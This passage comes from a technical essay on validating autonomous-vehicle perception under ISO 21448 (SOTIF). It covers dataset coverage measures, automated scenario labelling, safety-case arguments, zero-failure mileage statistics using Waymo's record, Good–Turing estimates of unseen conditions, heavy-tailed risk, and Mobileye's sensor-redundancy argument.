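The same problem affects the safety requirement, which began as a number of missed signs and became a percentage of frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, a model with a 95% detection rate would miss ten frames in a row only once in about 10 trillion attempts. If errors always lasted for the whole approach, the same model would miss one sign in twenty entirely. A requirement per sign, such as detection in at least a given number of frames before the car reaches 40 m, would rule out the second case.

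### Pairs instead of cells

When there are too many combinations of values to test, software testers have a standard method, which is to include every pair of values in at least one test and leave out most full combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this idea to datasets. Its *t-way coverage* is the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in the data, and pairwise coverage is the case t = 2.

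In the York example, three features have four values and three have three, so the number of pairs is:

3 × (4 × 4) + 9 × (4 × 3) + 3 × (3 × 3) = 48 + 108 + 27 = 183

Each image contains 15 of these pairs, one for each pair of features. About 20 well-chosen images could therefore reach 100% pairwise coverage.

The usual justification for testing combinations of a few conditions comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testers could find more than 90% of failures by trying combinations of two to four inputs. The paper says the approach should also suit neural networks, because a detector may be sensitive to a particular combination of object properties. It acknowledges that a fault can depend on more inputs than the tests combine.

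That concession is more serious for a perception model than for a program. In a program, one or two conditions in the code often determine whether a test reaches an error. A vision model uses the whole image, and several mild problems can add up. Light fog, dusk and a little dirt may be harmless alone or in pairs, yet together reduce a sign's contrast below what the model needs.

Hawkins's domain experts, for example, considered fog, low light and an obscured sign particularly hard in combination, so the team added images with all three to the York verification set. Pairwise coverage would not have required these images, because each pair of conditions could appear in a different image. The six features have 847 combinations of three values, and 20 images can contain at most 400 of them. Those 20 images would also miss at least 1,708 of the 1,728 combinations of all six features.

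Pairs don't reduce the number of samples needed for a statistical claim as much as it seems, either. The pair "high rain, dark" spans 144 cells. If all 59 successful samples come from one cell, they support a claim about that cell only. To support a claim about rainy nights in general, the developer has to draw the 59 samples at random from rainy nights as they occur on the road.

One variant of the method, from *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), lets engineers ask for more images of the combinations they consider important. In the paper's demonstration, software started from five camera images and synthesised six more to fill the missing pairs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes this variant as a way to limit combinatorial explosion by using domain expertise.

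*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) goes furthest in combining criteria. It requires a minimum number of tests for selected cells, tests at the boundaries between values, and coverage of all pairs or triples of the influential features. The same division makes sense for perception data. If experts picked 30 dangerous cells in the York example and required 59 independent samples of each, they would need 1,770 samples, which is feasible. Pairwise coverage would then be an easy way to check for gaps everywhere else, but it would not support any claim about the detection rate.

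A developer can also compare the combinations in two datasets without deciding which combinations should exist. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) measures the difference as the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. Suppose recordings from customers' cars contain 180 of the 183 pairs, and 18 of those 180 never occur in the training data. The difference is 10%, and the developer can collect examples of the 18 missing pairs next.

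### Development data and verification data

In the York example, the development data should contain an equal number of each sign, but Hawkins notes that the verification data should not be balanced in the same way. Developers deliberately over-represent rare cases in training data because a model trained on one severely damaged sign in every 10,000 images is unlikely to learn to identify such signs.

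An error rate measured on the same mixture would be badly misleading. Suppose dense fog makes up 1% of driving, and the model misses 20% of signs in fog and 1% otherwise. On the road, it misses

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.19%

of signs. On a dataset that is half fog, it misses 10.5%. Neither number is wrong, but only the first describes real driving.

A purely random sample of real driving has the opposite weakness. Only about 100 of 10,000 images would show fog, so a developer would learn very little about the condition that causes most concern. It is better to collect, say, 2,000 independent images with fog and 2,000 without, measure the two error rates separately, and weight them by how common the conditions are. The weights have to come from separate data on where and when the cars drive.

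The York team added extra images at the extremes to its verification set. This is a good way to test the robustness requirement, but the set's overall mean average precision is not a reliable estimate of performance on British roads unless someone weights the results.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), on aviation, proposes checking representativeness before completeness of combinations. It argues that adding data to correct the distribution changes the combinations, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check. This argument is not quite convincing, because adding recordings can never remove a combination that was already there. The conflict arises instead when a developer adds rare combinations to complete the set, which makes it less representative. A developer with one dataset would have to keep alternating between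 the two corrections, while one with separate sets, or with known weights, can satisfy both aims.

### Coverage without a list of conditions

Counting cells and pairs measures coverage only of the conditions someone listed. An alternative is to measure coverage in the model's *feature space*, where images with similar learned features are close together. Coverage could then be the share of verification images that have a development image within some distance r.

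This can reveal a gap nobody has named. If snow-covered signs are missing from the development data and the model represents them differently from clean ones, they will have no close neighbours in that data. But the percentage depends on the chosen distance r, and a large enough r gives 100% coverage for any dataset. A developer would need to show that errors become more frequent beyond r. Retraining also changes the features, so the coverage of an unchanged dataset may rise or fall with each new version of the model.

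A more basic problem is that the model's gaps are measured using the model itself. If it can't distinguish a half-hidden stop sign from foliage, an image of the sign will have thousands of close neighbours among ordinary pictures of trees and will count as covered. The fog results of Schmidt and colleagues were a milder case, because a distance of this kind barely separated images with light fog from clear ones.

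*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) combines the two approaches by measuring combinatorial coverage on learned features. The features are continuous, so someone still has to divide them into ranges.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid ranges altogether, though they work with measured conditions such as speed or altitude and not with images. They argue that operational design domains written by experts are often incomplete, and derive the domain from recordings. Each recorded point has an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as the new condition x moves away from it. The method combines them:

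α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · …

If two recorded points near x have affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If this exceeds a threshold, x belongs to the domain. The method suits conditions that vary smoothly and together, which a table of cells represents poorly. However, using it as evidence of coverage would be circular, because data always cover a domain defined by where those data lie. A developer would have to define the domain with one set of recordings and test coverage with another.

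### Automated scenario labelling

Developers who stay with a list have to label every recording against it. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this labelling in *SCOUT*, using 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each from the self-driving company Nuro. Their list of 68 types of conflict between road users, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path, came from a large American study of human drivers.

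The researchers labelled 10,000 scenes and used 8,000 of them to fine-tune a vision-language model, which then labelled the other 80,000. They trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, on those labels. SCOUT's input is the numbers that the car's perception software has already computed, not the video.

| Method | Time per scene | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 10–15 minutes | Not applicable |
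| Vision-language model | 69.4 seconds | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7.3 seconds | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 2.4 seconds | 0.58 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect result. Checking 80,000 scenes would take people 13,000 to 20,000 hours, while SCOUT would need about 160. SCOUT therefore makes it practical to check coverage after every new batch of recordings.

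The accuracy is harder to judge. Yildiz and colleagues treat the first 10,000 labels as human ground truth, but the labels came from a mostly automated tool built by experts. The vision-language model matched these labels completely in 76.2% of scenes and agreed on 84.5% of individual labels. If both rates cover the same 68 labels, the model must have gotten about 65% of them wrong, on average, in the scenes that didn't match completely. That is unlikely when most labels are "no", so the two rates probably measure different things.

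SCOUT's recall was 0.79, so it missed about a fifth of the conflicts. It also relies on the perception software's own numbers, which is a particular weakness for SOTIF. If the software didn't detect a motorcyclist in front of a low sun, those numbers may not reflect the near miss, and the scene won't be counted as a conflict. The list also leaves out weather, light and dirt, so it can show that a dataset includes vehicles turning across the car's path, but not that any of them did so in the rain.

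| Measure of coverage | A condition counts as covered when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | The full combination occurs often enough | Too many cells to fill |
| Pairs | Every two values occur together somewhere | Leaves most combinations of three or more untested |
| Distance in feature space | A development image lies close by | Cannot register what the model fails to represent |
| Automated labels | A labelling model reports the condition | Errors in the labels, most of all for rare conditions |

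### The safety case and its weak steps

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins builds one in fragments alongside the example, and ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex with a sample structure for machine learning. Put as a single chain, the argument for the stop signs is:

1. The car is acceptably safe if it misses no more than a set number of stop signs per 1,000 miles.
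2. It stays within that number if the model detects them in 95% of frames within 80 m.
3. The model does so if its mean average precision is at least 0.90 under all the listed conditions.
4. Tests on independent data show that it reaches 0.90.
5. Those data contain the listed conditions, correctly labelled.
6. The listed conditions are the ones that matter on the road.

Coverage of the development data gives a reason to expect that the model will pass the tests, but the tests have to show that it does, so coverage is not part of this chain. The 2024 draft of ISO's specification also suggests attaching a supporting argument wherever the case relies on an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The steps that most need one are the sixth, the fifth and, for fog, the fourth.

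The choice of features comes first because every later count depends on it. Hawkins calls the six features a simplified list, and some of its omissions are important. It leaves out snow, as well as water or dirt on the windscreen, which JAMA grades as a great effect for cameras. It also leaves out distance, although the first safety requirement is defined by distance. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, a sign 75 cm wide fills about 17 pixels at 80 m and about 69 at 20 m. A test set with mostly nearby signs could therefore fill all 1,728 cells and provide almost no evidence about detection at 80 m. Adding four distance bands would raise the number of cells to 6,912 and the zero-failure total to 407,808.

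*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) uses a longer list of conditions, presenting 503,875 images with 12 weather attributes, including road spray and water or snow on the windscreen. The attributes have 53 values, which could form up to 51 million combinations, depending on how the values are divided among the attributes. Even in this purpose-built dataset, images with spray or a wet windscreen are rare. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that real domains are too complex for tree-like lists of conditions. A probabilistic model can at least represent how often conditions occur together, whereas a table of cells treats every combination alike.

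Features that are easy to look up also tend to get more attention than those that matter. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) compare the domain a developer has defined with the domain recorded in a dataset. They can reconstruct the road layout from the car's position and a public map. The annotations rarely include the exact weather, and a weather service gives only a rough estimate afterwards. Temporary changes such as roadworks appear in neither the map nor the annotations.

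Coarse values also weaken the coverage argument. The York example doesn't define "high" rain or fog in physical units. Its values for obscuration are none, 10% and 50%, so a sign that is 30% hidden has no obvious place. A single value can also cover conditions that affect sensors differently. Under the labelling instructions in *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a scene is "rainy" if rain is falling, the road is wet and reflective, there are puddles, or the wipers are on. Falling rain and puddles impair a lidar in different ways, but a dataset could have thousands of "rainy" scenes and none with falling rain. Even with careful definitions, the error rate may vary within a cell, which requires separate tests.

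Label errors do the most damage in rare cells. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images show heavy rain. A labelling model correctly labels 95% of them but also applies the label to 2% of the other images. The dataset then appears to have 1,465 images of heavy rain, of which 990, or about two thirds, show something else. The developer would think the cell had nearly three times as many images as it does, and most of the test would consist of easy images. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) found that the accuracy of vision-language models at labelling weather varied substantially with the type of weather. A single average accuracy is therefore not enough. People should check a random sample from each rare cell, which takes little work because these cells are small.

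The last weak step is the evidence for fog. Hawkins considers fog particularly challenging for the camera in the example, and sets the target that the model should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The test adds artificial haze to images, and the chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. There is a problem with these numbers even if synthetic weather is realistic enough, which is a large, separate question.

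In a simple haze model, a level of 0.5 blends every pixel half and half with the colour of the fog, which halves the contrast everywhere. Real fog reduces contrast more for distant objects. With the fog formula from the section on sensors, half the contrast remains at distance d when visibility is about 4.3 times d:

| Distance to the sign | Visibility at which half the contrast remains |
|---|---|
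| 20 m | 87 m |
| 80 m | 346 m |

If the haze works this way, the test supports the requirement at 80 m only down to a visibility of about 350 m, which is fairly light fog. At a visibility of 100 m, a sign at 80 m keeps 9% of its contrast, which corresponds to a haze level of 0.91. The test also measures the model against the 0.90 threshold rather than against human drivers, so it doesn't show whether the model meets the stated target.

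Hawkins mentions that one possible response to such a finding is to renegotiate the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The developer could then remove the densest fog from the list and would need fewer samples, but the car would have to recognise when the fog exceeds the limit.

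## Arguing coverage from driving exposure and statistics

The argument for the stop signs ended by claiming that the listed conditions are the ones that matter on the road. Counting cells can't establish this because it only checks the dataset against the list, and developers have nothing to check the list itself against. Even the carefully prepared CV-HAZOP list kept growing after its first version. Developers have the same difficulty with traffic scenarios. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found it unclear when coverage is sufficient and reported no established method for deciding.

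Developers can also argue coverage from driving exposure, without first listing the triggering conditions. A test car that drives where and when customers will drive encounters every condition in the same proportion as they will, including combinations that nobody has listed. If it covers 3 million miles without a certain kind of failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once per million miles on average, whatever the cause. A list of conditions cannot support such a claim about unknown hazardous scenarios. But the driving has to be representative, and the distance required can be enormous.

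### From acceptance criterion to validation target

In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion sets the risk a developer will accept, and the *validation target* is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO notes that the target depends on the market and the operational scenarios, and that one criterion may need several targets.

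Emergency braking for no reason shows how the two connect. ISO included an example on this subject in an annex to its 2021 draft. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer accepts one injury per 100 million km from phantom braking. Someone gets hurt only if another car is following closely and its driver reacts too late. If a car follows closely 10% of the time, and one in ten of those drivers reacts too late, then one phantom braking in 100 causes an injury:

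allowed rate of phantom braking = (1 per 100 million km) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1 per million km

A test of 3 million km without any phantom braking would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this target. Measuring the injury rate directly would take 300 million km.

The reduction in test distance depends entirely on the two factors of 0.1, which also need evidence. Their values may vary with the triggering condition, as Reichenbächer and colleagues warned. If the road signs that cause the braking are mostly on busy stretches of road, where another car follows closely half the time, the allowed braking rate falls to one event per 5 million km and the required test distance rises to 15 million km.

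### How many miles without a failure

The zero-failure formula from the previous section works for distance too. If failures occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). For a confidence C, the developer therefore needs

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence this is about 3 / r.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made this calculation famous. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

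Measuring the death rate takes far longer than setting an upper bound on it. To measure it to within 20%, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96 / 0.2)². At the human death rate, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, accepts this arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. This is a fair reply for a company that already sells cars, but it means collecting the evidence after launch.

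The website Driverless Future criticises the RAND report for counting deaths rather than fatal crashes, since a single crash can kill several people. Counting deaths makes human drivers look about 9% worse, based on the site's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. The choice between fatal and injury crashes matters much more. American drivers have 56 injury crashes per 100 million miles, so 5.4 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that an autonomous car is no worse than human drivers on that measure.

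The comparison also depends on the place. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, presented slides with 2019 figures ranging from 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina (Koopman, 2023). A fleet would need 587 million death-free miles to match drivers in Massachusetts, but 173 million in South Carolina. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Koopman (2023) pointed out that the American average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches it would probably be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

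### What 271 million driverless miles show

Fleets have now driven distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

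Crashes with pedestrians are the most relevant to perception. Waymo counts seven in which someone was injured, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark. With seven observed events, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 13. Even if perception errors caused all seven crashes, pedestrian injuries from missed detections would therefore occur less than once per 20 million miles. This is strong evidence that the cars handle common dangers well. Waymo similarly argues that its cars regularly meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and could not have such low crash rates if they handled these situations badly.

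Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied 50 million miles that Waymo vehicles drove between 2021 and 2024 and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. In Austin, however, the rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president also warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

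For a rare perception failure, the relevant distance is what was driven under the condition that triggers it. If the sun is low and ahead of the car for 2% of Waymo's driving, the record contains 5.4 million such miles. Even with no failures, those miles would show only that failures occur less than once per 1.8 million miles of low sun. The record provides almost no evidence about snow, since Waymo notes that the five areas have no appreciable snowfall. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little.

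Crash counts also measure the whole car's performance. If the camera model misses a pedestrian but the lidar model doesn't, the car stops and the error doesn't appear in the crash statistics. The same is true if a remote worker helps the car out of a confusing situation. Of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 182 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, a category that includes crashes in which another driver ran into the Waymo.

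A weakness can be serious enough to stop a service without appearing in the crash record. Waymo suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction zones. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, found that federal records list no incident there related to freeway construction.

Deaths remain too rare for a conclusion, and Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse them separately. At one death per 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million miles without a death. The federal records include at least one death, a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and was then hit by another car. If this death counts, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman puts the distance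 at about a billion miles.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A mileage bound treats all failures alike. Developers can learn more from their recordings by also looking at how varied they are.

One method comes from the *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of working out how many football stickers someone has to buy to complete an album. The answer depends mainly on the rarest sticker. Suppose 90% of a car's scenes are dry, 8% rainy, 1.5% foggy and 0.5% show hail. The chance that n random scenes contain no hail is 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 598 scenes. By then, the chance of having missed fog is about 1 in 8,000.

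*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt et al., 2019) gives a rule for when to stop collecting data. Engineers sort recorded traffic into scenario types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, and count how often each occurs. They add a hypothetical unseen type and assign it a probability. A simulation then estimates how many recordings it would take to observe every type at least once, including the hypothetical one. If they already have more recordings than that and no new type has appeared, they can stop.

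The researchers tried this on a hypothetical collection of 50,000 motorway recordings with 45 types. In the simulation, a hypothetical type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 required 46,561 recordings at 99% confidence, so the collection was large enough. A probability of 1 in 100,000 required 512,982 recordings, more than ten times the size of the collection.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the simulation adds little to the zero-failure formula, which gives 46,050 recordings for the first case. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the probability is the hard part. If a car goes through two scenarios per mile, it would meet a one-in-10,000 scenario once every 5,000 miles on average. But Waymo's fleet, which added about 50 million miles to its record between April and June 2026, would meet such a scenario more than 700 times a week.

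The method also assumes that the recordings are independent and come from the right places. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. Their scenario types describe traffic behavior, so a developer interested in perception would need separate types for low sun, spray and dirt.

The *Good–Turing estimate* answers a more useful question, namely how likely the next observation is to be of a new type. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

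chance of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of observations, and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. The estimate works because any of the observations could have come last, and the last one is of a new type only if no other observation shares its type. This is true of N₁ of the N observations.

Suppose a developer has sorted 2,000 perception errors by cause, and 40 of the causes occurred only once. The chance that the next error has a new cause is about 40 / 2,000, or 2%, though with so few cases the true chance could plausibly be between 1% and 3%. At 2%, a fleet that records one error per 1,000 miles will find a new cause about every 50,000 miles.

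The Good–Turing estimate covers the combined probability of all unseen types, which the search for a single missing type does not. Suppose the road in the invented example also had 1,000 very rare types, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A collection of 50,000 recordings would include about 393 of them, 303 exactly once, and miss the other 607. Good–Turing gives 303 / 50,000, or 0.6%, which matches the combined probability of the 607 missing types. Hauer and colleagues' simulation would also show that the collection is incomplete, because the rare types already found would raise the requirement to about 500,000 recordings, but it would not estimate how often new types will appear.

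Both methods depend on how people define the types. Dividing "spray" into spray behind lorries, buses and vans will produce more types that occurred once, and so a higher estimate, than keeping a single category. The developer should therefore set the categories before counting. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

### The heavy tail

In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that developers who drive until something fails, fix it and drive on may never run out of surprises. Testing this way could become impossible if surprises have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which there are so many different rare events that together they matter.

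Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery wins. The chance of winning the US Powerball jackpot is about 1 in 292 million, so data on a million tickets would almost certainly not include a jackpot win. A model trained on those data would have no example of the most important outcome.

Driving reveals such events slowly. Suppose 10,000 conditions can cause trouble, and each occurs once per 100 million miles, so a fleet meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. After 10 million miles, the fleet has still not seen about 90% of the conditions (e^(−0.1)), and it meets a new one about every 11,000 miles.

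The outlook beyond that depends on how long the tail is. In the table, the longer tail has a million conditions that each occur once per 10 billion miles, so its total rate is the same as the shorter tail's.

| Miles driven | 10,000 conditions: share unseen | Miles between new ones | 1 million conditions: share unseen | Miles between new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% | 11,000 | 99.9% | 10,000 |
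| 100 million | 37% | 27,000 | 99% | 10,100 |
| 271 million | 7% | 150,000 | 97% | 10,300 |
| 1 billion | Less than 0.01% | 220 million | 90% | 11,000 |

After 10 million miles, the developer would have trouble telling the two cases apart. After a billion miles, the developer would have found nearly every problem if the tail were the shorter one. If it were the longer one, fixing every problem found in those billion miles would have reduced the rate of surprises by only 10%.

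Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. An obvious remedy is to add pictures of raincoats and safety vests, but Koopman says fixes don't always work. He cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects, though he says he has no proof, that bad behaviour is harder to correct in models that learn the whole driving task at once.

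### How much a heavy tail matters

The number of unseen conditions would matter little if nearly all were harmless. Koopman accepts that developers don't have to find every rare condition, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

In the example with 10,000 conditions, about 9,000 remain unseen after 10 million miles. If just one of these always caused a death, it would add one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the total rate for American drivers. To match that rate, the car would have to avoid a death in all but one in 9,000 of its first encounters with these conditions.

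That is a demanding requirement, but many new conditions resemble old ones. A model that has never seen a person dressed as a dinosaur may still recognize a pedestrian, and even if it classifies the person only as an unknown obstacle, the car will brake. There is little evidence on how often this works. The field tests of the sweeping vehicle probably overstate the danger, because they covered only conditions that analysts already expected to cause problems.

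Waymo's record allows a rough check. If its cars met a new condition every 10,000 miles or so, as with the longer tail, they have had about 27,000 first encounters. Its figures imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Even if new conditions caused all three, the 95% upper limit would be about one such crash per 3,400 first encounters. Human drivers have a serious crash about once per 4.8 million miles on the same streets, so a car would match them if it had one per 460 or so first encounters. On these assumptions, new conditions have not caused Waymo's cars to have as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers. Showing the same for deaths would require an upper limit of around one per 10,000 first encounters, which the data can't yet support.

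Developers can also weight the unseen conditions by severity. In the Good–Turing example, suppose three of the 40 causes that occurred once led to hazardous behaviour. The chance that the next error has a new and hazardous cause is then about 3 / 2,000, or once per 670,000 miles at one error per 1,000 miles. Three events are compatible with anything from once per 230,000 miles to once per 3.2 million. The estimate is also zero for any kind of harm that none of the causes seen once has produced, so it can't rule out the disasters that most concern Koopman.

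Developers can also drive more in difficult conditions. For example, showing that dangerous misses occur less than once per million miles in low sun takes 3 million miles in low sun. If low sun makes up 2% of ordinary driving, a fleet would have to drive 150 million miles to collect them. If the fleet drives only at the right times and in the right directions, it needs only 3 million. The developer then multiplies the resulting rate by 2% to get its contribution to overall risk.

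This is very efficient for known conditions. It also helps with unknown ones that tend to appear alongside known difficulties, such as a cyclist's unusual reflector that confuses the model only in low sun. It does not help with unknown conditions that appear without those difficulties, such as a person in a dinosaur costume on a clear afternoon, so a developer still needs some ordinary driving to find them.

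### When the model, the sensors or the city changes

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that any software update or change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience. He suggests that updates may arrive weekly.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It explains that separating them would reduce statistical power and that researchers commonly pool different versions when they study technologies such as emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's service has affected safety so far, but a SOTIF argument concerns the release about to be deployed. The table shows how much the evidence shrinks if a developer counts only part of the record, assuming that the failure in question never occurred.

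| Miles counted | Distance | Failure rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All driverless miles to June 2026 | 271 million | Less than 1 per 91 million miles |
| Miles added from April to June 2026 | About 50 million | Less than 1 per 17 million |
| All miles in Atlanta | 8.6 million | Less than 1 per 2.9 million |
| One week at the pace of April to June | About 3.8 million | Less than 1 per 1.3 million |

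With weekly updates, a release would be replaced long before anyone could show that its fatality rate is low. Discarding all miles driven on earlier releases seems too strict, however, because most updates change only part of the system. A developer could count each old mile as, for example, a tenth of a new one, but could not estimate that fraction from a record without failures. An average across releases can also hide a bad one. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that a fleet that causes less total harm than human drivers may lose that advantage if an update introduces a major safety problem.

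Restarting a test from zero after a fault is fixed is not always cautious enough, as Littlewood and Wright showed in a 1997 paper on testing safety-critical software, which ISO 21448 lists in its bibliography. Even after the fix, the failure is evidence that the developer's methods let such faults through. Treating the repaired system as new ignores that evidence, so in some cases the repaired system should have to pass a longer test than the original one.

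Perception models have an advantage here because developers can replay old recordings through a new model. If the new model detects all of 300,000 independently recorded pedestrians that the old one detected, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the update introduced new misses in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such cases. The recordings must not have been used for training. The claim covers only conditions that occur in them, and retraining may also have changed how the model responds to rare conditions that the fleet has never recorded.

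Replaying recorded drives works less well for the rest of the car than for perception. Hauer and colleagues describe a system that changes lanes too close to another vehicle. A new version keeps larger distances, so it doesn't change lanes in the same situation, and the recording no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing and that each new system needs new test cases. Perception has a milder form of this problem. If a new model detected a pedestrian earlier, the car would slow down earlier, and its camera would record different images from then on.

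A change of sensors makes the old recordings less useful even for perception. In the earlier radar example, the direct and reflected echoes nearly cancelled at 128 m with the sensor 50 cm above the road. If engineers mount the same radar at 70 cm, this happens at about 179 m. The old recordings have gaps at the wrong distances, and replaying them won't reveal the new gaps. In July 2026, Waymo began validating its current system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present before operating without one. Waymo evidently doesn't assume that its earlier miles fully apply to the new vehicle.

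How well evidence transfers between cities depends partly on the measure. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas. The reduction compared with human drivers varied much more, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, because human crash rates differ between cities. A developer entering a similar city could therefore use the absolute rate as a first estimate, then compare it with the local human crash rate.

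That estimate is only as reliable as the similarity between the new driving conditions and those already driven. In July 2026 Waymo also announced driverless operation in four more cities, including San Diego and Denver. San Diego shares much of its weather and road design with Los Angeles, where the cars had driven 67 million miles. Denver gets regular snow, but almost none of the 271 million miles were driven in snow.

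## Relying on sensor redundancy and self-monitoring

A developer with almost no recordings of snow could still argue that a car is safe in Denver if the car doesn't depend on any single model to handle snow. One sensor may detect what another misses. If not, the car may detect that its perception has become unreliable and slow down, stop or hand over to a driver. In either case, the developer doesn't have to show that every model was trained on every condition.

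Sensor physics supports the argument for redundancy, because radar still works in fog where cameras and lidar fail. Unlike a checklist, a second sensor also helps with conditions that nobody has thought of. A cyclist's unusual reflector may confuse the camera model, but the radar model is unlikely to fail for the same reason at the same moment.

### Mobileye's two channels

The driver-assistance supplier Mobileye has based its self-driving design on this argument. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production car combines the two subsystems, and each builds a full model of the surroundings. Mobileye contrasts this with the common design, in which each sensor supplies part of a single model, and calls those sensors complementary rather than redundant.

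Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the arithmetic. Weast, then an engineer at Intel and a vice president at Mobileye, sets a goal of one dangerous sensing failure per 10 million hours. Testing this directly would take at least 10 million hours of driving. If each channel fails once per 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is

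1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

By the zero-failure formula, showing one failure per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours per channel, or 300 hours for each of 100 test cars. If the failures are independent, the calculation is even cautious, because two failures in the same hour rarely overlap. With failures that last one second each, an overlap would occur about once in 180 billion hours. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver. His own figure for human drivers, one injury accident per 50,000 hours, makes it 2,000 times.)

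The 10,000-hour target is also easier to reach than it sounds. Weast counts a miss as a failure only if it makes the car break the rules of a safety model, such as keeping a minimum distance. Mobileye defines a perception error even more narrowly, as one that inevitably leads to a crash. A parked car that disappears from the output for one frame does not count as a failure under either definition.

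This approach could also answer Koopman's objection that every software update invalidates earlier miles. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* claims that updates to each subsystem need only tens of thousands of hours of validation data. A fleet the size of Waymo's, driving 3.8 million miles a week at an average of 20 mph, would collect 30,000 hours in just over a day.

Mobileye no longer treats a long average time between failures as sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) still calls it critical, but also requires eliminating unreasonable risk.

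### What one shared condition does to the arithmetic

Mobileye says that dividing perception by sensor type increases independence, and it calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' chances of missing it. This calculation is valid only if the misses are fully independent, which is a much stronger condition than "more independent".

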